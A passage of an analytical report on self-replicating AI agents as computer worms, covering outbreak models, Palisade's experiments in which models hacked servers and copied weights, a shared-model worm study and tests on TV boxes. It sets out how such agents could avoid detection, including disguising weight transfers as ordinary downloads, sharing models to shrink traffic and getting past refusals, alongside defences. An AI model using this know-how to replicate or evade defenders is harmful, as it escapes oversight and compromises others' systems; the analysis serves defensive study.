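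At these rates, an outbreak from a single host could also die out by chance, because somebody might clean up that host before it infected another. If the model treats infections and removals as random events, the probability that the outbreak dies out is g/b, or 43%. With ten hosts at the start, it falls to about 0.02%. An agent released on many machines at once is therefore much more likely to persist than one that escapes onto a single server.

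The times in the table assume unlimited targets, no removal and no saturation, meaning that networks never become congested and attackers never waste time on hosts that are already infected. With N set to 75,000 and no removal, the equation predicts that Slammer would have infected 90% of its targets in about 2.7 minutes. It actually took up to ten minutes, largely because of congestion.

The assumption about targets is the most doubtful one for the agent with a 54-minute doubling time. The calculation assumes that the agent can reach, break into and run its model on 75,000 servers, and that it spends no time finding them. Palisade's own public simulator also assumes unlimited targets. It produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours for an agent based on Claude Opus, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That implies a doubling time of about 53 minutes.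 Palisade's researchers describe the result as an upper limit.

The equation assumes that b and g are constant, although defenders usually work faster once an outbreak is in the news. It also assumes that a host can be infected again after somebody cleans it up. If people also patch the flaw, the host is no longer susceptible and N shrinks, so an outbreak can end even when b starts well above g. An agent that can find another way into a patched machine would weaken this effect.

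In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore quotes Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, as saying that nobody may soon be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Thousands of copies are plausible if there are enough suitable servers, since an agent that doubles every 54 minutes would reach 5,000 hosts in about 11 hours. But defenders could still shut the agent down if they removed copies faster than it made new ones. Palisade's experiment didn't test this because it had no defenders.

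### Would the transfer give an agent away?

The security experts in Live Science's May 2026 report expected such large transfers to look suspicious. This would slow an agent down only if the transfer stood out from ordinary traffic and someone acted on it.

These transfers are modest compared with what modern connections can carry. A 1 Gb/s connection can carry 10,800 GB in a day, so a 54 GB file would use 0.5% of its daily capacity. On a home connection with 20 Mb/s of upload, the same file would use a quarter of the daily capacity, and the six-hour transfer might disrupt the household's video calls. The 13.5 GB version would use about 6% of the home connection's daily capacity.

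Most connections are idle for much of the day, however, so ordinary traffic is a better comparison than capacity. If a server normally sends 20 GB a day, an extra 54 GB nearly quadruples its traffic, and even a simple monitoring system should flag that. If it normally sends 5,000 GB, the increase is about 1%. On a home connection, a 13.5 GB download would be unremarkable, since some video games exceed 100 GB. Uploads of that size are less common, although a backup of a family's photos can be larger.

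Routine downloads can be far larger where people work with AI. Z.ai's page links to copies of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face and a similar site, ModelScope. Anyone who installs the 16-bit version downloads about 1,500 GB, which is about 28 times the size of the 54 GB file.

The direction and destination of a transfer are probably better signs that an agent is copying itself than the transfer's size. When engineers install a model, the data usually come in from a well-known site. An agent that copies its weights from one company's server to another's sends them out, possibly to an address the server has never contacted before, and a defender could set an alert for such transfers. The alert would be less useful if the new host downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, since this would look like an ordinary installation, at least on a machine where people install models.

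Noticing the transfer may not be enough to stop it. At 1 Gb/s, the 54 GB file arrives in 7 minutes, probably before anyone has read the alert. But the record of the transfer shows where the copy went, so defenders could follow such records from host to host and clean up the whole chain. That would raise g even if they blocked no transfers.

There is some evidence that organisations miss intrusions by AI agents. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing, and that two of the organisations did not notice. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and Chan doesn't mention any transfer of weights. The two organisations might have noticed if the models had also moved 54 GB of data.

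To settle this, researchers would need to know how much data GPU servers normally send and receive, how often people download models to them, and how many defenders would notice an unexpected transfer of weights. Experiments so far have measured none of these. Palisade's agents worked on machines without ordinary users or traffic. A test on a realistic network, with a security team that didn't know when the transfer would happen, would be much more informative.

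Relying on model size as a barrier makes the most sense when the weights are secret, because an agent based on a closed frontier model would first have to get them out of its developer's data centre. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this hard for current models, partly because the files are so large and partly because some companies have begun to add safeguards. A developer can, for example, cap how fast data leave the servers that hold the weights. Copying 5,000 GB of weights would take about an hour at 10 Gb/s, but 4.6 days under a cap of 100 Mb/s. The agent would then need somewhere to run, and at 8 bits the weights alone would fill 63 accelerators with 80 GB of memory each. Such a cap does not protect open-weight models, since their weights are already public.

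## Experiments in which a model copies itself to GPU servers

An agent that installs its full weights on every host needs more from its hosts than any other design. Researchers have still made it work several times since late 2024, always on servers with the accelerators it needs.

### Earlier tests

Two early studies came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), an agent had to start a second copy of itself on the machine it was already running on, so it didn't need to send its weights over a network. A model with 70 billion parameters succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and one with 72 billion succeeded in 9 of 10.

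In the next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) added a separate target. They tested 32 agents, each built on a different open-weight model, and gave them the login details they needed. Eleven copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The two most successful models, with 123 billion and 33 billion parameters, did so in 70% of trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary PC, also succeeded. The paper gives its success rate as 30% (three of ten trials) in one place and 10% (one of ten) in another.

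The target was an isolated part of the same physical server, with its own 80 GB accelerator. Pan and colleagues allowed two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for smaller ones, mainly because larger files take longer to copy. The 123-billion-parameter model would take up 246 GB at 16 bits per parameter, about three times the memory of the target's accelerator. Its copies must therefore have used quantised weights or kept part of the model in the server's ordinary memory. These methods sometimes let a host run a model that would otherwise be too big for its accelerator, though usually with some loss of quality or speed.

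In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the component skills of self-replication instead of the whole process. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, set five leading models 86 tasks in 20 families, covering obtaining money and computing power, getting weights out of a developer's servers, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The models could rent cloud servers and extract weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

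The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The score, pass@10, is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model can reach 50% on a task it completes in only 7% of attempts. An agent that has to get many steps right in a row needs to be much more reliable than that.

Later results have superseded most of this. The success rate AISI measured on self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to Air and colleagues. In Palisade's May 2026 study, agents had to break into the target themselves, copy everything across and start the new copy in one run, steps that earlier work had kept separate or left out. The Fudan result with a 14-billion-parameter model is still of interest because the smallest model that completed Palisade's harder test was nearly twice that size.

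### What Palisade tested

In most of Palisade's runs, the agent and its target were isolated parts of one GPU server, connected by a virtual network. The target ran a web application that the researchers had deliberately written with a flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to take full control of the target, and install a working copy of the model and harness there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests, and the copy did not have to attack anything itself.

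The researchers did more than 1,000 runs in total. The table gives the results for the first target. The A100 and H100 are data-centre accelerators made by Nvidia, and each one in the experiment had 80 GB of memory.

| Model that ran the agent | Weights it copied | Accelerators for those weights | Working copies / runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
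| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | One A100 | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | One A100 | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | One A100 | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | Two H100s | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
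| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |

The closed models installed Qwen rather than themselves, so the 81% for Opus 4.6 is the rate at which it set up another developer's model on a machine it had broken into. The experiment did not measure how often Opus could copy itself.

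The hardware is expensive to buy, but Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 per hour and of one A100 at $1 to $2, so anyone who wanted to start such an agent could afford the first host. The later hosts cost the attacker nothing, but each must have similar hardware.

The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did better than the 122-billion-parameter model, which needed twice as many accelerators. But there were few runs, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 22% to 47% for the smaller model and 10% to 33% for the larger one). The smaller model was also newer and used a different harness. Still, there is no sign in these results that an agent needs the larger model to succeed against easy targets.

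The two models with 35 billion parameters allow a cleaner comparison because they ran on the same accelerator but came from successive generations. The older one took full control of the target in 36% of runs and the newer one in 81%, a difference too large to put down to chance. The newer model also produced four working copies while the older one produced none, though four successes in 31 runs could be luck.

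### Whether to count refusals

Air and colleagues left out runs in which the model refused the task, which raises some of the rates a lot. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, but Opus 4.6 in only 4 of 40.

The higher rates, which leave out refusals, are closer to what an agent could do for someone who deliberately releases it. Such a person can reword the task until the model accepts it, or train an open-weight model further to remove its refusals.

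Refusals matter more if an agent spreads with unmodified weights. Each new copy receives the instructions again and may refuse them, which ends that branch of the outbreak. But the refusals were too erratic to be a reliable safeguard. The same Qwen model refused in 62% of runs against the first target, in none against the second, and in 78% against the third.

### Where the attempts failed

The agents were much better at breaking in than at setting up a copy afterwards. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs, and in 35 it found the model weights to copy, but it transferred them to the target in only 8. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in all 35 runs in which it had taken control. The weights were about 119 GB in each case, so the improvement came from the models' ability to handle a large transfer.

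Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to the agent producing more text than the model could take into account at once, or to a transfer running into a time limit. They distinguish these causes from limits on what the models can do. But the timeouts are partly an effect of size. A worm of a few kilobytes either transfers almost immediately or fails, whereas an agent that moves 119 GB has to start the transfer, wait, check on it and perhaps resume it. A large file can therefore lower the success rate as well as the speed, at least if the model handles waiting poorly.

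Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights are much smaller, completed the transfer in all 27 runs that reached the copying stage. In 11 of those runs, it then failed to get the model running on the target. The target had the right accelerator, so suitable hardware does not guarantee that an agent can use it.

Among agents that had already taken control, 57% succeeded with Qwen3.6-27B (16 of 28) and 30% with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (9 of 30). These are the figures to compare with Fudan's 70%, because Fudan's agents had access to the target from the start. The newer models did no better on this part, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

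### A chain across four countries

A worm needs its copies to make further copies, so Palisade also tested chains. In the laboratory version, the researchers started an attack on a new target from a server that a Qwen3.5-122B-A10B agent had set up, then repeated the process. The success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, again without refusals.

The decline came from failures to launch the copying job, transfer the weights or start the model, not from worse hacking. Agents took control of the second and third targets in about 95% of runs, compared with 64% for the first. A copied weights file is also identical to the original, so the model does not degrade between generations. Some of the failures may be due to the software set-up that each copy inherited, since an agent had put it together and no engineer had tidied it up.

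In most of the laboratory runs, Palisade's software started the attack on each new machine. When the copying agent had to start the next attack itself, 2 of 32 runs succeeded with the 122-billion-parameter model and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The chain that took 2 hours and 41 minutes ran across four rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server and did not intervene again. The agent broke into the American server, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the server in Finland, and the next copy did the same to the one in India. Each target had a different flaw, and the instruction contained nothing about how to exploit them. The researchers stopped the experiment after three hops, when the last copy was still running and could have continued.

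This is good evidence that transfer time is a minor limit between data centres. The average hop took 54 minutes, including the time to find the flaw, break in, install software and load the model. Copying 16-bit weights over the full 54 minutes would have needed an average speed of only 134 Mb/s, which is slow for a server in a data centre. According to The Decoder, Palisade found crossing a border no harder than moving between machines in the same region.

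Copying the weights over a home connection would be much slower, but an agent of this kind would seldom have a reason to do so, because few homes have an 80 GB accelerator.

One successful chain shows that the process can repeat, but it is weak evidence of how reliably it does. If each hop had the 33% success rate that Qwen3.6-27B achieved against the first target, and each copy had only one attempt, three hops in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. A copy that failed could usually try again, though, because a failed attack leaves the copy's own host intact.

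Failed attempts also slow the spread. If every copy makes one attempt every 54 minutes and a third of the attempts succeed, the number of copies grows by a third every 54 minutes. It then doubles in about 2 hours and 10 minutes, instead of 54 minutes. With unlimited targets and nobody removing copies, an agent would need about 35 hours to reach 75,000 hosts, more than twice as long as if every attempt succeeded.

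### Downloading the weights instead

Some agents worked out that the model was public, so they downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of sending them themselves. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Opus 4.6. Zhou and Freeman also mention repeated downloads from a public site as an option for an AI worm.

If the new host can download the weights from elsewhere, the old host needs to send only the harness and the instructions, which are small. Even a home computer with a slow uplink could then start copies on fast servers. The data sent between hosts is closer in size to a conventional worm, although every host still needs the full model.

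An agent that downloads its weights from a public site depends on that site. The site's operators could slow down or block suspicious downloads, or keep records that help investigators find infected machines. These measures would probably be a weak defence for popular models, because many people download them for ordinary reasons and other sites host the same files. Air and colleagues point out that a copy has no outside dependencies once it has its weights, so blocking downloads would prevent new copies without stopping existing ones.

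Downloading the official public version may not work if the agent's model has been modified, for example to remove its refusals. The public version still has those refusals, so a copy that uses it may refuse to continue. The modified weights would have to be public too, or the agent would have to send them itself. An agent based on a closed model can't download its weights at all, since no public site has them.

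### Suitable hosts, provided in advance

Every target that Palisade provided had accelerators with enough memory to run the model and enough free disk space for the weights, so the agents did not have to search for such machines. Testing Slammer only on computers that ran the vulnerable Microsoft database would similarly show that the worm worked, but not how many victims it could find.

The targets were also easy to break into. Each had one deliberately simple flaw and stored login details where an agent that exploited the flaw could read them. Air and colleagues say that real web applications rarely do this, so a real attacker would usually need further steps to take over the machine. The targets also had no firewall for web traffic, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection software. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted by Landymore, compared such test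 environments to "soft jelly" and expected the agents to do much worse in a company with even moderate monitoring.

The study measured part of the spread rate b in the epidemic equation, under favourable conditions. It did not measure the susceptible population N or the removal rate g, which determine whether an outbreak would grow and where it would stop. An agent with a 33% success rate could therefore reach a hundred thousand servers or never find a second host.

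Some of the study's choices made the agents look weaker than they could be. Palisade used general-purpose harnesses, didn't adapt its instructions to any one open-weight model and didn't train any model for the task. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that these choices matter, since they got a 2024 model to copy itself in 70% of trials with a simple harness, though with access provided. An attacker who spent a few weeks preparing would probably improve on Palisade's rates for copying and starting the model, but preparation wouldn't add accelerators to machines that lack them.

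Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, described the agent to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached". That fairly describes how it behaved, but the planner also accounts for the agent's size, since it takes up 119 GB and needs two H100s.

### Are the hardware barriers fixed?

Air and colleagues expect the shortage of suitable servers to ease as capable models get smaller and people install more GPUs. An agent might also get around the shortage by using distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, by replacing its own model with another, or by using software that runs models more efficiently.

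Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are both below 40 billion parameters, which the research group Epoch AI treats as the limit for a top consumer graphics card. It is therefore plausible that they could copy themselves to some gaming PCs as well as data-centre servers, but Palisade ran both models only on 80 GB accelerators. A card like the RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so a model with 27 billion parameters fits only if its weights are quantised to 8 bits or fewer. At 8 bits, only about 5 GB would be left for the cache and everything else. Quantisation may also make the agent less reliable over a long task.

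Substitution is the only one of these routes that Palisade's runs illustrate directly, because Opus 4.6 installed Qwen instead of a copy of itself. The result is less alarming than the 81% suggests, since the new copy runs on Qwen and its next attack succeeds at Qwen's rate, which was between 6% and 19% depending on the target. Opus would take part only at the start of the outbreak. Palisade's simulator produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours for Opus by assuming that every copy is as capable as the original, which would be possible only if Opus could copy its own weights.

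Distillation has the same drawback in a milder form, since the smaller model usually keeps only part of the larger one's ability. An agent that reduces its hardware needs in either way can run on more hosts but is worse at taking them over, unless small models improve enough to make up the difference. Guan and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by letting many weak hosts share a model that runs on a few strong ones.

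## An experiment in which many infected machines share a few models

Guan and colleagues tested a design in which a camera or an office PC can host a working copy of the agent without storing any part of the model. The team, from the universities of Toronto and Cambridge, the Vector Institute and the software company ServiceNow, published its results in June 2026. On average, the agent copied itself to about 20 of 33 machines in a week.

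### What sharing a model changes

Only machines with a suitable GPU receive the model. A copy on a weaker machine has only the harness, which sends text prompts to a GPU host and should switch to another host if that one goes offline.

Sharing the model greatly reduces the data the agent has to move. Sending a 54 GB weights file to each of 20 hosts takes 1,080 GB, while sending it to only four takes 216 GB. The other 16 only exchange text with the GPU hosts. Each target required hundreds of model calls, but this text is small compared with the weights. At about four bytes per token, even 500 calls of 10,000 tokens each come to only 20 MB, about five times the size of WannaCry.

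Premise 1 of the argument from size, that an agent must copy its weights to each new host, is therefore false for most hosts. Premise 3, that the copying is slow and easy to see, applies only to the GPU hosts. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly relied on premise 3 when he told Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, that defenders still have an edge because such worms must move large model files, and that this edge will shrink as models get smaller. Sharing a model reduces the edge even if models stay the same size.

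Premise 2, that few hosts can run the weights, is still true. But the shortage now limits how much reasoning all the copies can do in total, rather than directly limiting how many machines the agent can infect.

### The model and the test network

Guan and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one 80 GB GPU, and withheld its name to avoid helping criminals. They ran it in quantised form without further training. Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (2026) describes the model as running on normal computers, but very few normal computers have such a GPU.

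The test network had 20 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows machines, four small devices such as a printer and a camera, and five Linux machines designated as GPU hosts. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. Every run began with one copy of the agent on an additional machine, with no information about the network's layout or flaws.

Five of the 33 hosts had GPUs. That share, 15%, is probably higher than in an ordinary company. In an appendix, Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. They divide about $472 billion of revenue by reported prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. Those prices give 12 to 19 million, and some of the revenue came from networking equipment. Data centres also often put eight GPUs in one server, so there are far fewer hosts than GPUs.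 The estimate shows that suitable hardware exists in large numbers, but it doesn't show how much of it shares a network with office PCs and printers, and many law firms and hospitals may have none.

### How far the agent got

| Stage | Average hosts per run | Share of the 33 hosts | Success rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% | 82% |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 70% | 44% |
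| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The copies formed chains of about five generations on average, and seven at most. The agent exploited an average of 23.1 hosts, which is 70% of the whole network and 73.8% of the 31.3 hosts on which it identified a flaw. Guan and colleagues write that it exploited 73.8% of the network, and several news reports repeated that figure as "nearly three-quarters".

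Most individual attempts failed. The paper's results for each host add up to 337 successful break-ins in 996 attempts, or 34%, and about 31% of attempts produced a working copy. In issue 467 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark multiplies the success rates for the three stages and gets about 37% for the share that produced a working copy. His figure is higher because his break-in rate weights every host equally, although the agent made many more attempts on the difficult hosts.

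The agent made up for failed break-ins by trying again. It took over some machines in nearly every run, but two others in only one run out of 15. In about two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the model found the right flaw and chose a suitable technique but failed because of mistakes in the code it wrote. A more capable model would make fewer such mistakes.

The agent could also use flaws that became public after its model's training ended, because it could read published security advisories. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws. The set of machines vulnerable to a conventional worm is more or less fixed on the day of its release, but the set vulnerable to this agent can grow whenever someone publishes a new flaw.

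### The infected machines did not run the model

In the main runs, the model ran on GPUs outside the test network, not on the infected machines. The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they put them all in one shared pool. The copies sent their requests to the pool through the machine where the run began. Guan and colleagues present this setup as a later stage of an outbreak, when the agent has already captured GPU hosts elsewhere.

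The agent spread to 20 machines although no GPU inside the network was running a model, so having no GPUs doesn't protect a company. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the worm cannot operate without finding a more powerful machine. That is true, but the machine can be in another company or country, as long as one infected host can reach it.

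In the main runs, all the reasoning ran on the laboratory's own GPUs, which were available from the first minute. The runs therefore did not show that an outbreak can sustain itself on stolen compute, meaning computing power used without its owner's consent. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that started with a single GPU might spread more slowly.

Guan and colleagues tested the missing step, installing the model, separately. They attached real GPUs to the five designated hosts, gave the agent administrator access, and had it install the model and start a copy that used it. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), while starting an ordinary copy, without its own model, worked in 30 of the 32. They think better preparation would close much of the gap. Sharing models also makes a failed installation less of a setback. When one of Palisade's agents could not get the model running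 on its target, it had no working copy there, whereas this agent could still start a copy that used another host's model.

The two tests together give a rough estimate of how much computing power the agent would have captured. It took control of an average of 3.7 of the five GPU-designated hosts per run. The average might have been higher without a set-up error that made one of them impossible to break into in 10 of the 15 runs. If the agent had installed the model on 69% of those it controlled, it would have had two or three model hosts by the end of the week. The researchers supplied two GPUs per run, which was realistic for the end of a run but generous for the beginning.

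### How many copies can one GPU serve?

Each A100 in the pool could answer about three requests at once, and each of the newer 96 GB cards about six, limited by the memory left for the key-value cache after loading the weights. In each run, the whole pool could answer about ten requests at once, and about 20 copies were sharing it by the end of the week. Two GPUs might support more than 20 copies, because a copy doesn't need the model while it waits for scans and commands to finish. The researchers did not vary the number of GPUs, so the maximum is unknown.

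The number of infected hosts grew roughly linearly at first and then more slowly. The epidemic equation predicts exponential growth at this stage, because each new copy should add to the spread. A fixed supply of model time could explain the difference. If two GPUs can support only a certain number of attempts per day, additional copies mostly wait for GPU time. Guan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the small size of the network probably contributed too.

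If model time is the bottleneck, the outbreak can grow exponentially only if the agent keeps capturing GPUs. Two GPUs supported 20 new copies in a week, or about 1.5 per GPU per day. Suppose that the agent can get the model running on 70% of the GPU hosts it infects, and that each has one GPU. The time in which the number of model hosts doubles then depends on how common GPU hosts are:

- If 15% of new hosts have a suitable GPU, as in the test network, the number doubles about every 4.4 days.
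- If 1% have one, it doubles about every 66 days.
- If 1% have one but each of those is a server with eight GPUs, it doubles about every 8 days.

These figures are rough, and an agent that looked for GPU servers first would do better. But they show that a shortage of GPUs can slow an outbreak a lot, even though most of the infected machines don't need a GPU.

### Removing the GPU hosts

If defenders cleaned up a tenth of the model hosts each day, the number of model hosts would still double about every 12 days with GPUs on 15% of hosts, but it would shrink in both of the 1% cases. Defenders could therefore stop an outbreak from growing by finding a small minority of the infected machines, if they can tell which ones run the model.

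Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of infected hosts does not neutralise the worm, because the surviving copies redirect their requests. This can't be true if the subset includes every model host. The other copies would then have nothing to direct them unless they found another model, though they might stay on their machines and resume if a model host came back.

The researchers did not test the design's protection against a single point of failure by removing model hosts during a run. The main runs lacked this protection, because disconnecting the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model.

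An accident suggests that removing nearly all the ordinary copies may not stop the spread. In a run they excluded from their results, the researchers had left a file with the network's administrator passwords in the agent's code. The agent found the passwords and spread much faster than usual. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop all the copies but missed one, which started a second wave because it still had a model to query and working passwords.

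### A week for 20 hosts

Growing from one copy to 21 in seven days takes about 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours on average. Code Red doubled about 60 times as fast, and Slammer about 16,000 times as fast.

The speed of a larger outbreak is hard to predict because it depends mostly on whether the agent could capture more GPUs as it spread, which the main runs did not test. If the number of hosts kept doubling every 38 hours, the agent would reach 75,000 hosts in about 26 days. If it kept adding three hosts a day, as it did with two GPUs, it would need about 70 years.

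The run with leaked passwords shows that the agent can spread much faster when it doesn't have to work out how to break into each machine. Companies often reuse passwords or store them where an intruder can find them, so on a real network the agent could spread quickly at times, with long slow periods in between. Guan and colleagues say that the slow pace gives defenders more time than a conventional worm would, but they expect this time to shrink as models and hardware become more efficient.

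### A flaw in every machine and no defenders

Every host had a planted flaw and no antivirus software. The network had no active firewall or intrusion detection system, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues say their results don't measure whether the agent could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones, or survive on a network that people were defending.

Secure machines would slow the agent down even if they never detected it. In the experiment, it made about 3.3 attempts for each new copy. If nine out of ten machines had no usable flaw and the agent tried each secure machine once, it would make about 12 attempts per copy and spread nearly four times more slowly. Each failed attempt also uses GPU time, whereas Slammer sent only one packet per failed attempt.

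The agent failed to take control about 44 times per run, and each failure gave a defender another chance to notice it. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that even basic monitoring could flag some of the scanning and repeated break-in attempts. Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, told The New York Times that AI systems are clumsy and do strange things that can trigger defences.

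A criminal's version would probably be harder to detect, since the researchers deliberately gave theirs no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. That seems right, so the removal rate in a real outbreak is still unknown.

### Is each new infection free?

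Guan and colleagues claim that each additional infection costs the attacker nothing because the victims' machines supply the computing power. Live Science quotes Tom Vazdar, who teaches cybersecurity and AI at the Open Institute of Technology, as saying that the cost falls to "essentially zero".

Guan and colleagues note that earlier worms were also nearly free to spread. A worm that tailored its attack to each machine at that price would be new. Until now, tailoring has taken skilled people a lot of time, so attackers have mostly saved it for valuable targets. If tailoring were nearly free, an attacker would have a reason to break into a printer, if only to use it as a base for the next attack.

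The computing power would be cheap even if the attacker paid for it. Running two GPUs for a week takes 336 GPU-hours. At the $1 to $2 per hour that Air and colleagues give for renting an A100, each run would cost $336 to $672, or about $16 to $33 per new copy. Stealing computing power would matter more in a large outbreak, since 75,000 hosts would cost $1.2 million to $2.5 million at the same rate. It would also mean that no rental company could close the attacker's account.

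Outside experts mostly doubt whether the infections would happen at all. O'Reilly told Goldman that monitoring, authentication and the everyday friction of real companies could change the outcome dramatically. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, called the claim that the worm could target almost any device "technically correct and emotionally misleading". Each failed attempt costs the attacker no money, but it uses scarce GPU time and may lead a defender to a model host, and losing one would be a serious setback.

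Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, was more alarmed. He considers the result more important than Anthropic's Mythos because it shows that an ordinary open-weight model is now good enough to drive a worm. The experiment supports his claim about open-weight models, at least for networks as badly secured as this one.

### Proposed defences

Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders look for the traces the prototype worm left, use AI to find flaws in their own networks before an attacker does, and install patches faster. To limit the spread, they recommend dividing networks into segments and checking a user's or device's authorisation at every request. They say on their website that even basic segmentation would have substantially reduced the worm's reach.

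Isolating the GPU machines is the defence best suited to this design. The Hacker News (2026) recommends it because a single compromised GPU server could run the model for every infected device on an undivided network. It also advises watching for language models that start running on unexpected machines. In the test network, isolating the GPU hosts would have meant closely guarding five machines instead of 33.

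That would not have stopped the main runs, because the model ran outside the network. Defenders would also have to restrict outgoing connections. A printer has little reason to exchange text with an unfamiliar server, so a company can block such traffic without much inconvenience. Blocking it is harder on office PCs, whose users may send text to AI services all day.

Patching is less effective against this agent than against a conventional worm, but it still helps, because many of the prototype's ways in were published flaws. The rest were common programming errors, bad configurations, and weak or reused passwords. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, told The New York Times that a perfectly secure system is not currently feasible. But defenders can stop an outbreak without securing every machine if each model host leads, on average, to fewer than one new model host before somebody cleans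 it up.

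## Experiments with small models on cheap devices

Guan and colleagues' agent could spread to a camera only because a GPU elsewhere ran its model. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, who work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, asked whether an agent could instead run entirely on cheap household devices. They ran separate tests of what such an agent would need but did not build one. The model that did the work in these tests was often not the one that ended up on the device.

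| Test | What did the work | Model that ran on the hosts | Hosts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 Android TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Nine types of hardware | Worked on eight types |
| Spread | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight emulated Android devices | All eight in 4 of 5 trials |

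### One model across 15 TV boxes

A language model consists of layers, each of which does a calculation with its own weights and passes the result to the next. Software can therefore put different layers on different machines and send the intermediate results between them, so no machine has to hold the whole model, as 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) explains. Other researchers had already run large models on groups of consumer computers this way.

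Zhou and Freeman used 15 off-brand TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 for the set. Their model, a version of Google's Gemma 4, takes up 13 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it could not fit on a single box with 4 GB of memory. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) points out in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？* that the researchers bought, connected and configured the boxes themselves. No agent had to find the boxes, break into them or install anything.

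The model generated one token every 2.6 seconds. Splitting a model this way adds memory but not speed, because each token passes through all 15 boxes in turn. While the model generates a single text, 14 boxes are idle at any moment. This version of Gemma 4 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so a dense model of the same size would probably have been several times slower.

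At 0.39 tokens per second, the boxes can generate about 33,700 tokens a day. If an agent has to generate 100,000 tokens per machine, as in the earlier example, it needs about three days for each, plus time to read the results of its commands.

A second copy of this model needs 15 more boxes. At 100,000 tokens per box, the agent would have to write 1.5 million tokens, so doubling would take about 45 days, not a few. To double every three days, it could use only about 6,700 tokens per new box. It might manage that if the boxes were all the same product and what worked on the first also worked on the rest. It would have more trouble with a mixture of ovens, cameras and televisions. A group of boxes could also write several texts at once, each at a different point in the chain, which would raise the group's total output without finishing any one text sooner.

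A group also stops working when one of its boxes goes offline, until another box takes over the missing layers. People unplug their TV boxes and restart their routers. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online together only 46% of the time. Unplugging one box would make the other 14 in its group useless without a spare, although it would make no difference to a large network of infected devices as a whole, as 量子位 writes. With spares, each copy of the model takes up more than 15 devices.

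### What two million TV boxes add up to

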